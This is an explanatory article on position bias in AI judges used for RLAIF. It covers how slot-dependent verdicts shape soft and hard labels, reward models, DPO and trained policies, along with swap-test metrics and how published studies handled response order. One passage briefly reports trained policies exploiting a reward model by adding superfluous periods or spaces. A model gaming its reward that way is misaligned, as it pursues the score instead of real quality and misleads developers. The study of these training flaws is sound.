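# How position bias in AI judges affects preference labels, reward models and trained policies

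## How an AI judge's choices become training labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using another AI model, the judge, which decides which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers collect many thousands of these decisions and train the language model on them, so that it produces more responses like the ones the judge chose. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where human annotators make the comparisons. Much of its appeal is that AI labels are cheaper than human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a judge's label cost about 6 cents and a human label about 67 cents, at 2023 prices.

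A judge reads both responses in a single prompt, one after the other. A response's place in that order, first or second, is its slot. Judges often favor a response partly because of its slot, an error called position bias. Verdicts that depend on slot distort leaderboard rankings, and when they are used as training data, other models learn from them.

### From a prompt to a label

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a study of language models as graders, includes two chatbot answers to the question "What are some business etiquette norms when doing business in Japan?" Both answers list seven points, and both cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. One, called "the bowing answer" here, starts with bowing and adds advice on dress and on learning a few Japanese phrases. The other, "the handshake answer", starts with a handshake and bow and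 adds advice on formal meetings and indirect communication. The study used the pair for grading, not training, but a training pipeline works on pairs of the same form. The probabilities and rewards attached to the pair below are invented for illustration.

In a training pipeline, both responses usually come from the same model, sampled twice on the same prompt. Sampling involves chance, so the two differ. The model is typically an early version of the policy, the language model that developers are training.

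The next step is to write the judge's prompt. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a multiple-choice layout, with the conversation first, then a principle for choosing, one response after "(A)", the other after "(B)", and finally the words "The answer is:". The principle for each comparison was drawn at random from a constitution, a written statement of how the AI should behave, which replaces case-by-case human verdicts. This constitution was a list of 16 short principles about harmlessness, one of which asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic, where Bai and Kadavath worked, moved away from lists in January 2026. Its current constitution is a long document that gives reasons for its values, and its Claude models use the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. For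 the etiquette question, the principle would concern helpfulness, but the layout could stay the same. A person or script would still have to put one answer at (A) and the other at (B).

The developer can get a label without having the judge write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" right after "The answer is:". Suppose the bowing answer is at (A), and the log-probabilities are −0.7 for "A" and −1.1 for "B". These correspond to probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.33, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.60 for "A" and 0.40 for "B". Lee and colleagues did the same with the tokens "1" and "2".

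The pair (0.60, 0.40) is a soft label, which gives each response a probability of being better. A hard label records only the winner, here the bowing answer, and omits how close the judge was to undecided. A developer who sees only the judge's written verdict gets only a hard label.

When a judge writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning usually commits to one option, so the probability that follows is close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues clamped these probabilities, first to between 20 and 80 percent and then to between 40 and 60 percent, which worked better. Without the clamp, their policies learned to give more extreme responses. For judges that answered without reasoning, Bai and colleagues found soft labels much better than hard ones. They suggested this was because those judges' probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options with a probability of 60 percent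 were right about 60 percent of the time. This explanation is plausible, though their evidence on both clamping and soft labels was mostly qualitative.

### From labels to a reward model

Each label covers one pair of responses, but reinforcement learning needs a score for any response the policy might produce, including ones no judge has seen. Developers therefore train a reward model to generalize from the labels. The usual kind is a scalar reward model (many papers say "pointwise"), which takes the prompt and one response and returns a single number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard construction, a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs the number.

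The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those numbers to preferences. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The chance that one response beats another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. Suppose that partway through training, the reward model gives the bowing answer 1.2 and the handshake answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, so the model predicts a 69 percent chance that the bowing answer wins. Adding 5 to both rewards would leave the prediction unchanged, because it depends only on the gap.

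Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels more probable. For a hard label with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

For a soft label that gives $y_1$ probability $p$, the loss weights the two possible outcomes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big], \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

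With the gap at 0.8 in favor of the bowing answer, three different labels have these effects:

| Label | Loss | Effect of a training step on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, bowing answer wins | 0.37 | widens it |
| Soft, 0.60 for the bowing answer | 0.69 | narrows it, toward 0.41 |
| Hard, handshake answer wins | 1.17 | narrows it, then reverses it |

The top two rows come from the same reading of the same judge, but they push the reward model in opposite directions. Training on a soft label moves the gap toward the value at which the model's prediction equals the label (here $\log(0.60/0.40) \approx 0.41$). Training on a hard label alone would keep widening the gap forever. In practice, the other data limit the gap, since one set of parameters has to fit thousands of pairs, many of which would narrow it.

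The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for slot. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with reward models for images, states the formula's assumption that preferences depend on the individual qualities of the two candidates and not on any interaction between them. A scalar reward model's input doesn't include whether a response was at (A) or (B) when the judge chose. If slot influenced the label, the reward model can only fit that influence through something in the text or leave it unexplained.

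A pairwise reward model, by contrast, reads both responses together and predicts which is better. *LLM-Blender* (2023), an early system of this type for ranking candidate outputs, joins the prompt and the two candidates into one sequence, so it also has a first and a second slot. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a production recipe for chat characters, trains both types of reward model on the same preference data and, for the pairwise one, puts the better response in a random slot. If the better response always came first in the training data, a pairwise model could reach a near-perfect loss by answering "first" every time.

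Pairwise reward models can be very sensitive to response order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order moved the score of one such model, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on an instruction-following benchmark. The paper's own training method randomizes the order whenever it collects rewards.

### From the reward model to the policy

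In the reinforcement learning stage the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it trained on.

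If the reward model scores etiquette answers higher when they mention dress, the policy will tend to mention it. This is harmless if it makes the answer better, but a feature that raises the reward without improving the response is an exploit. Lee and colleagues may have seen a small exploit in their policies, which often ended summaries with superfluous periods or spaces after reinforcement learning. The team removed these before showing the summaries to human raters.

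In the standard setup, the judge is not used at this stage. It labeled its pairs earlier, and a scalar reward model now scores responses one at a time. *CharacterFlywheel* follows this pattern, using scalar scores to guide reinforcement learning and its pairwise model only for evaluation. Position bias can therefore reach the policy only through the reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes that intermediate step. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above and worked out which policy maximizes it for a given reward. Turned around, the result expresses the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences. Substituting into the reward-model loss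 gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

which trains the policy on the labeled pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The labels are the same ones, errors included. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, write out the case where a judge's label replaces the human one. The loss keeps its form, but it now fits the judge's preferences, and wherever these differ systematically from human preferences the policy's objective is biased. Position bias is one of the differences they list.

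A judge can also supply rewards during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate each new response on its own, from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8 give an average of 7.1 before rescaling. Since the judge sees one response at a time, there is no first or second slot to favor. Position bias becomes possible again if the judge compares pairs during training.

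### One pair, two labels

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports how the March 2023 version of GPT-4 judged the etiquette pair in each order. GPT-4 chose the first answer both times, describing it as more detailed and wider in range. It cited the advice on dress and language, which the other answer lacked, when the bowing answer came first, and the advice on titles, eye contact and communication when the handshake answer did. The study's default prompt for such comparisons included an instruction to avoid position biases.

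Read alone, either verdict looks like a considered judgment with reasons taken from the text. As hard labels, they are the top and bottom rows of the table above. Training on one widens the reward gap in favor of the bowing answer, while training on the other pushes toward reversing it. A developer who runs the judge once per pair gets only one of these labels, depending on which answer happened to be at (A), and the resulting data point doesn't show that the other order would have produced the opposite label.

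Position bias has persisted in judges newer than the 2023 version of GPT-4. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested more recent models on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 samples. It chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them, and the summary shown first both times in only one.

Training on such labels raises the question of how they affect the reward model and the policy.

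## How order effects in a judge are defined and measured

The effect of slot-dependent labels on training depends on how many there are and which slot they favor. Neither can be measured by running the judge only once per pair. The usual check is a swap test, in which the same judge reads the same pair twice, with the slots exchanged the second time. The pair is order-decided if the judge picks the same slot both times, whereas picking the same response both times means the slot did not determine the verdict. In the etiquette pair, for example, GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first.

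Randomness can look like position bias. Language models sample their output, so a judge may change its verdict on an identical prompt. A judge that chose at random would pick the same slot in both orders on about half of all pairs, even though it favored neither slot. To distinguish randomness from bias, a tester has to repeat the same order several times as well as swap it.

A swap test also can't detect content bias, a preference for some feature of a response other than its quality. A judge that always picks the longer response will pick it in either slot, so it will pass every swap test even when the longer response is worse.

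### Three metrics, worked on ten pairs

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, measured these behaviors with three metrics:

- **Repetition stability** is the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer to a prompt, averaged over all prompts. The order stays the same across the repeats.
- **Position consistency** is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same response in both orders.
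- **Preference fairness** gives the direction of the order effect. It runs from −1, when the judge picks the first slot every time, to +1, when it picks the second slot every time.

The published formula for preference fairness looks complicated, but it simplifies. Let $n_1$ be the number of order-decided pairs that went to the first slot, $n_2$ the number that went to the second, and $n$ the number of all pairs. The formula multiplies each count by its share of the order-decided pairs, subtracts, and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. The subtraction gives

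$$\frac{n_2^2 - n_1^2}{n_1+n_2} = n_2 - n_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{preference fairness} = \frac{n_2-n_1}{n}.$$

The table below shows invented results for a judge comparing responses X and Y on ten prompts. The judge compared each pair three times with X first and once with the order swapped. Each "1" or "2" is the position of the response it picked, and the last column compares the first run with the swapped run.

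| Pair | Longer response | X first, three runs | Y first, one run | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | X both times |
| 2 | X | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | X both times |
| 3 | Y | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Y both times |
| 4 | X | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | X both times |
| 5 | Y | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Y both times |
| 6 | Y | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Y both times |
| 7 | X | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | second slot both times |
| 8 | Y | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | second slot both times |
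| 9 | X | 2, 2, 1 | 2 | second slot both times |
| 10 | Y | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | first slot both times |

Repetition stability is 0.97, the average of nine pairs that score 1 and pair 9, which scores 2/3. Position consistency is 6/10, or 0.6. Of the four pairs decided by order, the judge chose the second slot in three and the first in one, so preference fairness is (3 − 1)/10, or 0.2. Shi and colleagues measured similar scores of 0.97, 0.62 and 0.23 for Gemini 1.5 Pro on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions.

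Pair 9 shows how randomness can change the result of a swap test. If the tester had used the third run instead of the first, the judge would have picked X in both orders and the pair would have counted as consistent. The judge may also have a content bias, since all six consistent verdicts favored the longer response. The swap test can't show whether those responses were better or just longer.

Three extreme judges would score as follows, on average over many pairs:

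| Judge | Repetition stability (three runs) | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always picks the second slot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always picks the longer response | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A judge can give the same verdict on every repeated run and still choose entirely by the order in which the answers appear. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found milder versions of this among 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement with itself on repeated runs, 0.992, and also the strongest preference for one position.

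Preference fairness can also mislead on its own. If the four order-decided pairs in the ten-pair table had split two and two, preference fairness would be 0, but four of the ten verdicts would still depend on order. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) measures direction differently, as the first slot's share of the inconsistent pairs, which would be 1/4 in the table. It found that consistency, direction and agreement with human rankings do not vary together across judges, so none of them can substitute for the others.

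Norman and colleagues report the absolute difference between the first slot's share of wins and one half. In the table, the first slot wins 8 of the 20 verdicts in the swap test, a share of 0.4, so the difference is 0.1. When there are no ties, this measure is half the size of preference fairness, so readers can compare results across the two studies.

### Splitting a score into content and order

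Counts of verdicts don't show how strongly slot pulled on each pair. If the developer can read the judge's token probabilities, a finer measurement is possible. Let $s(a,b)$ be the log-odds that the judge picks the first slot when response $a$ is there and $b$ is in the second. For a judge unaffected by order, $s(b,a) = -s(a,b)$, because swapping the responses would only reverse the sign. For any other judge, the two scores split into

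$$\text{content part} = \tfrac12\big[s(a,b) - s(b,a)\big], \qquad \text{order part} = \tfrac12\big[s(a,b) + s(b,a)\big].$$

The content part is the preference for $a$ over $b$ that remains after the responses swap places. The order part is what the first slot adds, whichever response is in it. Adding the two parts gives $s(a,b)$, and subtracting the content part from the order part gives $s(b,a)$.

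In the invented numbers for the etiquette pair, the bowing answer had a probability of 0.60 at (A), a log-odds of 0.41. If the judge then reads the pair in the other order, it might give the handshake answer, now at (A), a probability of 0.70, a log-odds of 0.85. The content part is then (0.41 − 0.85)/2 = −0.22, and the order part is (0.41 + 0.85)/2 = 0.63. Without the order part, the bowing answer's probability would be 0.44 instead of 0.60. The judge therefore slightly prefers the handshake answer on content, and the original label favored the bowing answer only because it was at (A).

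For a judge that always picks the more probable option, a pair is order-decided exactly when the order part is larger in absolute value than the content part. A fixed bias toward one slot therefore flips verdicts on close pairs but not on pairs where the content strongly favors one response.

One pair gives one order part, and a judge's order offset describes its behavior over many pairs. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for correcting judges, estimated it by giving every response a score and every judge a single offset:

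$$\text{log-odds that judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j = s_{ki} - s_{kj} \pm b_k,$$

with a plus sign when $i$ is in the first slot and a minus sign when it is in the second. The offset $b_k$ is positive for a judge that favors the first slot. The model assumes that the offset is the same for every pair, which is a simplification.

It's tempting to check for order effects by correlating the scores from the two orders. A judge unaffected by order would give a correlation of −1, so a strongly negative correlation looks reassuring. But correlation ignores averages, and a constant offset changes only the averages. Here are five invented pairs with an order part of 1.5 each:

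| Content part | $s(a,b)$ | $s(b,a)$ | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | −0.5 | $a$ both times |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | first slot both times |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | first slot both times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | first slot both times |
| −2 | −0.5 | 3.5 | $b$ both times |

The correlation between the two score columns is exactly −1, yet three of the five pairs are order-decided. More generally, if the content and order parts are uncorrelated across pairs, the correlation equals

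$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{order}) - \operatorname{Var}(\text{content})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{order}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{content})}.$$

A constant offset has zero variance, so it drops out of this formula however large it is. The correlation does detect an order effect that varies from pair to pair. Averaging the order parts reveals a constant offset, and here the average is 1.5.

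### What order sensitivity depends on

Shi and colleagues ran 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families through more than 150,000 evaluations. The judges compared answers from about 40 models on 22 tasks, taken from MT-Bench and the software-design benchmark DevBench. Even at a sampling temperature of 1, which lets outputs vary, most judges gave consistent verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, with repetition stability above 0.85. Randomness therefore can't explain most of the order effects they found.

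Position consistency varied widely with both the judge and the task. On MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku fell to 0.23, while Gemini 1.5 Pro rose to 0.84 from 0.62 on MT-Bench. Llama 4 Scout, in an additional test of open models, had the largest change, from 0.79 on MT-Bench to 0.12 on DevBench. In the DevBench pairs where order decided its verdict, it nearly always chose the response in the second slot.

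GPT-4o-mini's results vary just as widely across several later studies. Norman and colleagues found that its verdict changed with order on 13 percent of MT-Bench items and 38 percent of items in JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. In *BayesJudge*, it picked the same slot twice on 30 percent of pairs of news summaries. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 78.7 percent on the WP-Bench dataset. These studies differ in their prompts and in how they treat ties, as well as in their tasks, so a single swap-test rate would be a poor summary of GPT-4o-mini's position bias.

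In Shi and colleagues' data, judges were much more consistent when one response was clearly better, as the decomposition predicts. But part of this result comes from how they measured the quality gap. They used the distance between a model's win rate and 50 percent, calculated the win rate from the judge's own verdicts, and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win. Inconsistency therefore pulls the measured gap toward zero. If a judge is consistent on only 20 percent of pairs, the win rate can't be more than 10 points away from 50 percent.

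*Pair Difficulty Matters* avoids this circularity. Its judges compared texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were for students to understand, so the size of the gap came from people. Position bias again occurred mostly on close pairs. I take this as the better evidence for the effect.<br>

Shi and colleagues found that response length had little effect on preference fairness. They fitted regressions to predict fairness and measured how much removing each variable worsened the AIC, a score that balances fit against complexity. Removing response length worsened it by 15 points, compared with 230 for the quality gap and 1,462 for the judge's identity. The regressions used average lengths, so they show that long responses barely change the order effect, but not whether judges prefer the longer of two responses.

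### Which slot judges favor

The belief that judges favor the first answer goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. For its 2023 test, the study sampled GPT-3.5 twice on each question, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed them to three judges in both orders:

| Judge | Consistent | Favored first slot | Favored second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
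| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

All three judges leaned toward the first slot, but Claude-v1's lean reversed when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* renamed the assistants in the prompt. It then favored the second slot on 28.7 percent of pairs and the first on 11.2 percent. Much of its apparent position bias had been a preference for the name "Assistant A". An ordinary swap test moves the responses but leaves the labels in place, so it measures the combined effect of the slot and its label.

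The direction of position bias varies by judge and task. Of the 15 judges that Shi and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, 11 leaned toward the second slot, some of them only slightly. GPT-4 leaned slightly toward the second slot on MT-Bench and toward the first on DevBench. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still cites the 2023 study for the statement that judges tend to prefer the answer presented first.

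*BayesJudge*, from October 2026, found that three newer judges preferred the response in the second slot, but by very different amounts. The judges compared 1,000 pairs of machine-written news summaries from SummEval, a dataset with human quality ratings. They ran at temperature 0 and answered with a single letter, with ties allowed. The paper's bias parameter, β, is positive when a judge favors the first slot. The parameter enters the log-odds twice, once for each response, so the order offset is 2β.

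| Judge | β | Order offset | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.2 | 38 | 68 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.1 | 27 | 273 | 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.7 | 1 | 794 | 0.79 |

The last column is calculated from the counts, and its sign is opposite to the offset's because preference fairness is positive when a judge favors the second slot. An offset of −4.7 means that, leaving ties aside, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second summary in an evenly matched pair with odds of about 110 to 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is close to neutral, and the uncertainty band around its offset includes zero. The offsets are weaker evidence than the counts because the data didn't include the judges' token probabilities, so a statistical model had to estimate the offsets from the letters the judges chose.

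Even Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much weaker slot preference on MT-Bench than on the news summaries. Norman and colleagues measured it at 0.041, equivalent to a preference fairness of about 0.08, either positive or negative, which is roughly a tenth of the news summary value. The two studies used different material and different prompts, and neither tested which of these caused the difference.

Across their 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found slot preferences from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models did not reliably score lower. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 0.083. The study switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, and their results might differ with it on. A judge with a low score can still decide some pairs by order, because pairs where it favors the first slot cancel out pairs where it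 favors the second. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight judges on responses containing advertising, counted every verdict that did not stay with the same response when the order was swapped. The average rate was 31 percent, and the best judge's was 24 percent.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments in both orders from 21 judges and found that the fitted offsets differed in both sign and size. Reports can also disagree about a single model. GPT-4o-mini favored the second slot in *BayesJudge*, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that it mostly chose the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A count of first-slot wins is weaker evidence than a swap test because it also rises when the better responses happen to come first.

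The 2023 finding that judges favor the first answer therefore covers only three judges, one kind of prompt and very similar answers. A developer who relied on it and discounted wins by the answer shown first would make Claude Haiku 4.5's labels on the news summaries more biased.

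## How published AI-feedback training handled response order

Whether a judge's position bias affects the training data depends on the labeling procedure. Some developers had the judge compare each pair of responses once and used the result. Others had it compare each pair in both orders and combined the verdicts, or got labels without showing the judge two responses together. None of the studies below trained two models that differed only in whether the labeling corrected for order, so the methods are much better documented than their effects.

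### One order per pair

Bai and colleagues made their harmlessness comparisons from prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. They had a chatbot answer such prompts, criticize its answers and rewrite them, then fine-tuned a language model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model gave two responses to each prompt, and the judge compared them. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a language model 140,335, so there were 182,831 AI labels, one per prompt. Labels for helpfulness still came from people. The reward model also trained on 135,296 of those, so about 57 percent of its data came from the judge.

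In the basic version, the judge was a pretrained language model with no training as an assistant. Its prompt began with a few solved examples. In the other version, which used clamped probabilities, the judge was a chatbot trained to be helpful, and it reasoned step by step before choosing.

The main text and appendices of *Constitutional AI* do not describe swapping the two responses, randomizing their order or testing whether a swap changed the label. Both responses came from the same model, so neither position was reserved for a stronger model. But the judge apparently labeled each pair in only one order.

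Several parts of the procedure reduce other errors but not position bias. Bai and colleagues report that varying the principle from one comparison to the next made the reward model's scores more robust, because no single wording dominated the labels. But a judge that favors option (B) can do so under all 16 principles. On a test set of 438 comparisons, the team also sampled the judge's reasoning five times per question and averaged the probabilities, which raised accuracy slightly. Averaging repeated runs with the responses in the same order reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a position preference that affects every run.

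Clamping weakens labels decided by response order, but it weakens sound labels equally. Suppose a judge, after reasoning, assigns 98 percent probability to whichever response is at (A). Clamping lowers that to 60 percent, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.41 in favor of a response that won only because of its position. A response that would have won in both orders also gets 60 percent and the same gap.

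The judge's probabilities are well calibrated, but this doesn't rule out a large order effect if the check pools the two slots. Suppose options rated at 60 percent are right 48 percent of the time at (A) and 71 percent of the time at (B). Mixed in equal numbers, they are right about 60 percent of the time, so the judge looks calibrated even though it overrates those at (A).

The solved examples in the prompt are another possible source of slot preference. The appendix prints six for the judge that reasoned before answering, and (B) is the right answer in four of them, including the last. Language models can pick up such patterns, so the examples may have led the judge to favor (B). This is a reason to run a swap test, though with only six examples it isn't evidence of bias.

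Anthropic used nearly the same labeling procedure a year later. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether one broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones. They generated 97,706 questions that probed for traits such as a stated desire for power. A chatbot with 6.4 billion parameters answered each question twice, and a pretrained judge with 175 billion parameters chose between the two answers, labeled (A) and (B). For each comparison, they randomly chose one of nine wordings of the humanity principle. They don't mention response order in their description of the method or in their technical appendices.

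Kundu and colleagues trained one reward model on these AI labels alone, so human labels could not dilute any order effect. They trained another on the AI labels and an equal number of human helpfulness labels. Because the human labels were hard, they converted the AI labels to hard ones too, which makes an order effect worse on close pairs. In the etiquette example, the bowing answer's 0.60 at (A) is a small error as a soft label, but converting it to a hard label makes the wrong answer the outright winner.

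Kundu and colleagues considered averaging each label over all the principles, which they expected to give better data, but left this for future work because of the compute it would require. For the humanity principles, averaging would have taken nine judgments per pair, while judging each pair in both orders takes two.

Response order may have affected one of Kundu and colleagues' results, although they didn't examine this. In an earlier experiment on five specific traits, they trained reward models on responses from chatbots of three sizes and kept the judge the same. Responses from the smallest chatbot gave the best reward model. They suggested that a large chatbot's two answers often mean the same thing and differ only in structure, so the judge decides on structure and the reward model learns spurious patterns. Judges are also most likely to choose by order when two answers are this similar.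 The larger chatbots' pairs may therefore have had more labels decided by order, which could explain part of the result. A swap test on the three sets of pairs would have shown whether they differed in this way.

Randomly assigning responses to slots is the precaution that takes the least compute, because it needs no extra judgments. *CharacterFlywheel* and the rubric-based reward modeling method, both from 2026, use it, though not for a judge's stored labels. It prevents one slot from always holding the better response or the output of one particular model, but it doesn't make any individual verdict less dependent on order.

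### Both orders, averaged

Lee and colleagues at Google had an AI judge every pair twice. They took existing pairs from public datasets and replaced the human labels with AI labels. For summarization, they used about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the two summaries in a pair often came from different models. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, each with more than 40,000 training pairs.

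The judge was usually PaLM 2 L, the largest of three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 language model. For summaries and helpfulness, it wrote out its reasoning before answering "1" or "2". For harmlessness, its prompt included two solved examples, one with the answer "1" and one with the answer "2", and it answered without writing out its reasoning.

The harmlessness prompt asked which response was *more harmful*, which reverses the effect of a slot preference on the label. A judge biased toward answering "1" would mark the first response as more harmful, so that response would lose. Developers therefore need to know both what the prompt asks and which slot the judge favors to tell which response benefits.

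Lee and colleagues ran the judge twice on each pair, swapping the responses the second time, and averaged the two sets of probabilities. In the etiquette example, the bowing answer had a probability of 0.60 in the first slot and 0.30 in the second. The average is 0.45, so the label now slightly favors the handshake answer. If a judge reasons before answering and is nearly certain both times, but its choice depends on the order, the average is about 0.5. That label trains the reward model to score the two responses about equally.

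Judging twice doubled the estimated cost of labeling, from about 3 cents to 6 cents per label. Each run had about 830 tokens of prompt and 61 tokens of reasoning.

Lee and colleagues also ran a swap test on the summaries and had the judge reason before answering. The fairness column below is calculated from their percentages, and a positive number again means the judge favored the second slot.

| Judge | Order-decided pairs | Slot favored in those pairs | Preference fairness | Agreement with human labels |
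|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | first, in 94% | −0.16 | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | second, in 91% | 0.17 | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | second, in 99% | 0.55 | 62.7% |

The smallest judge changed its choice of response more often than a coin flip would have when the order was swapped. Lee and colleagues generated the reasoning at temperature 0, and nearly all the verdicts that depended on order favored the same position, so randomness can't explain this. PaLM 2 L and PaLM 2 S had similar rates of position bias but favored opposite positions, so a developer who switched from L to S to save money would have reversed the direction of the bias.

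These rates probably understate position bias in the training data. Lee and colleagues ran the test on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, filtered to keep only those where human annotators strongly preferred one summary. The reward models were trained on the full training sets, which included close pairs, where order is more likely to decide the label.

Lee and colleagues suggest that position bias is one reason smaller judges agreed less with people. A rough estimate of its effect assumes that, on order-decided pairs, the averaged label matched the human choice only half the time. For PaLM 2 XS, those pairs would then contribute 28 of the 62.7 points of agreement. The other 34.7 points would come from the 44 percent of pairs it judged consistently, so it would have agreed with people on 79 percent of those pairs. The same calculation gives 80 percent for PaLM 2 S and 84 percent for PaLM 2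 L. On this assumption, the three judges were fairly similar when they chose by content, and XS did worse mainly because it chose by position so often. The assumption may be too pessimistic, since the averaged label can still favor the human choice on an order-decided pair. In that case, XS agreed with people on less than 79 percent of the pairs it judged consistently.

### Policies trained on averaged labels

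Lee and colleagues trained summarization policies with both their largest judge, PaLM 2 L, and their smallest, PaLM 2 XS. They called the run with PaLM 2 XS "same-size" RLAIF because the policy was also that size. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with PaLM 2 L to the fine-tuned baseline 71 percent of the time, and the policy trained with PaLM 2 XS 68 percent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

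A policy trained on labels from a judge that decided 56 percent of its test pairs by slot was almost as good as one trained on labels from a judge that decided 18 percent that way, but this doesn't show that position bias hardly matters. Both policies learned from averaged labels, so the comparison can't show what uncorrected labels would have done. The judges also differed in general ability, which affects the quality of their reasoning and verdicts as well as their position bias. And a p-value of 0.07 doesn't establish that the policies were equally good.

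The result shows that a heavily order-biased judge can still train a useful policy when the developer averages its verdicts over both orders. Averaging may be the reason it worked, but Lee and colleagues did not run the experiment needed to find out, either in the main paper or in the appendices. They would have had to train another policy on the same judge's labels from only one order.

Lee and colleagues tested how a different labeling choice, the judge's prompt, affected the trained policy. They compared two policies that differed only in the prompt used for labeling. Labels from the first prompt agreed with people 76.1 percent of the time, and labels from the second 78.0 percent. Evaluators preferred the policy trained with the second prompt in 59 percent of direct comparisons. If changing the prompt can visibly affect the policy, then judging each pair of responses in only one order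 instead of both might too. Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only one pair of policies.

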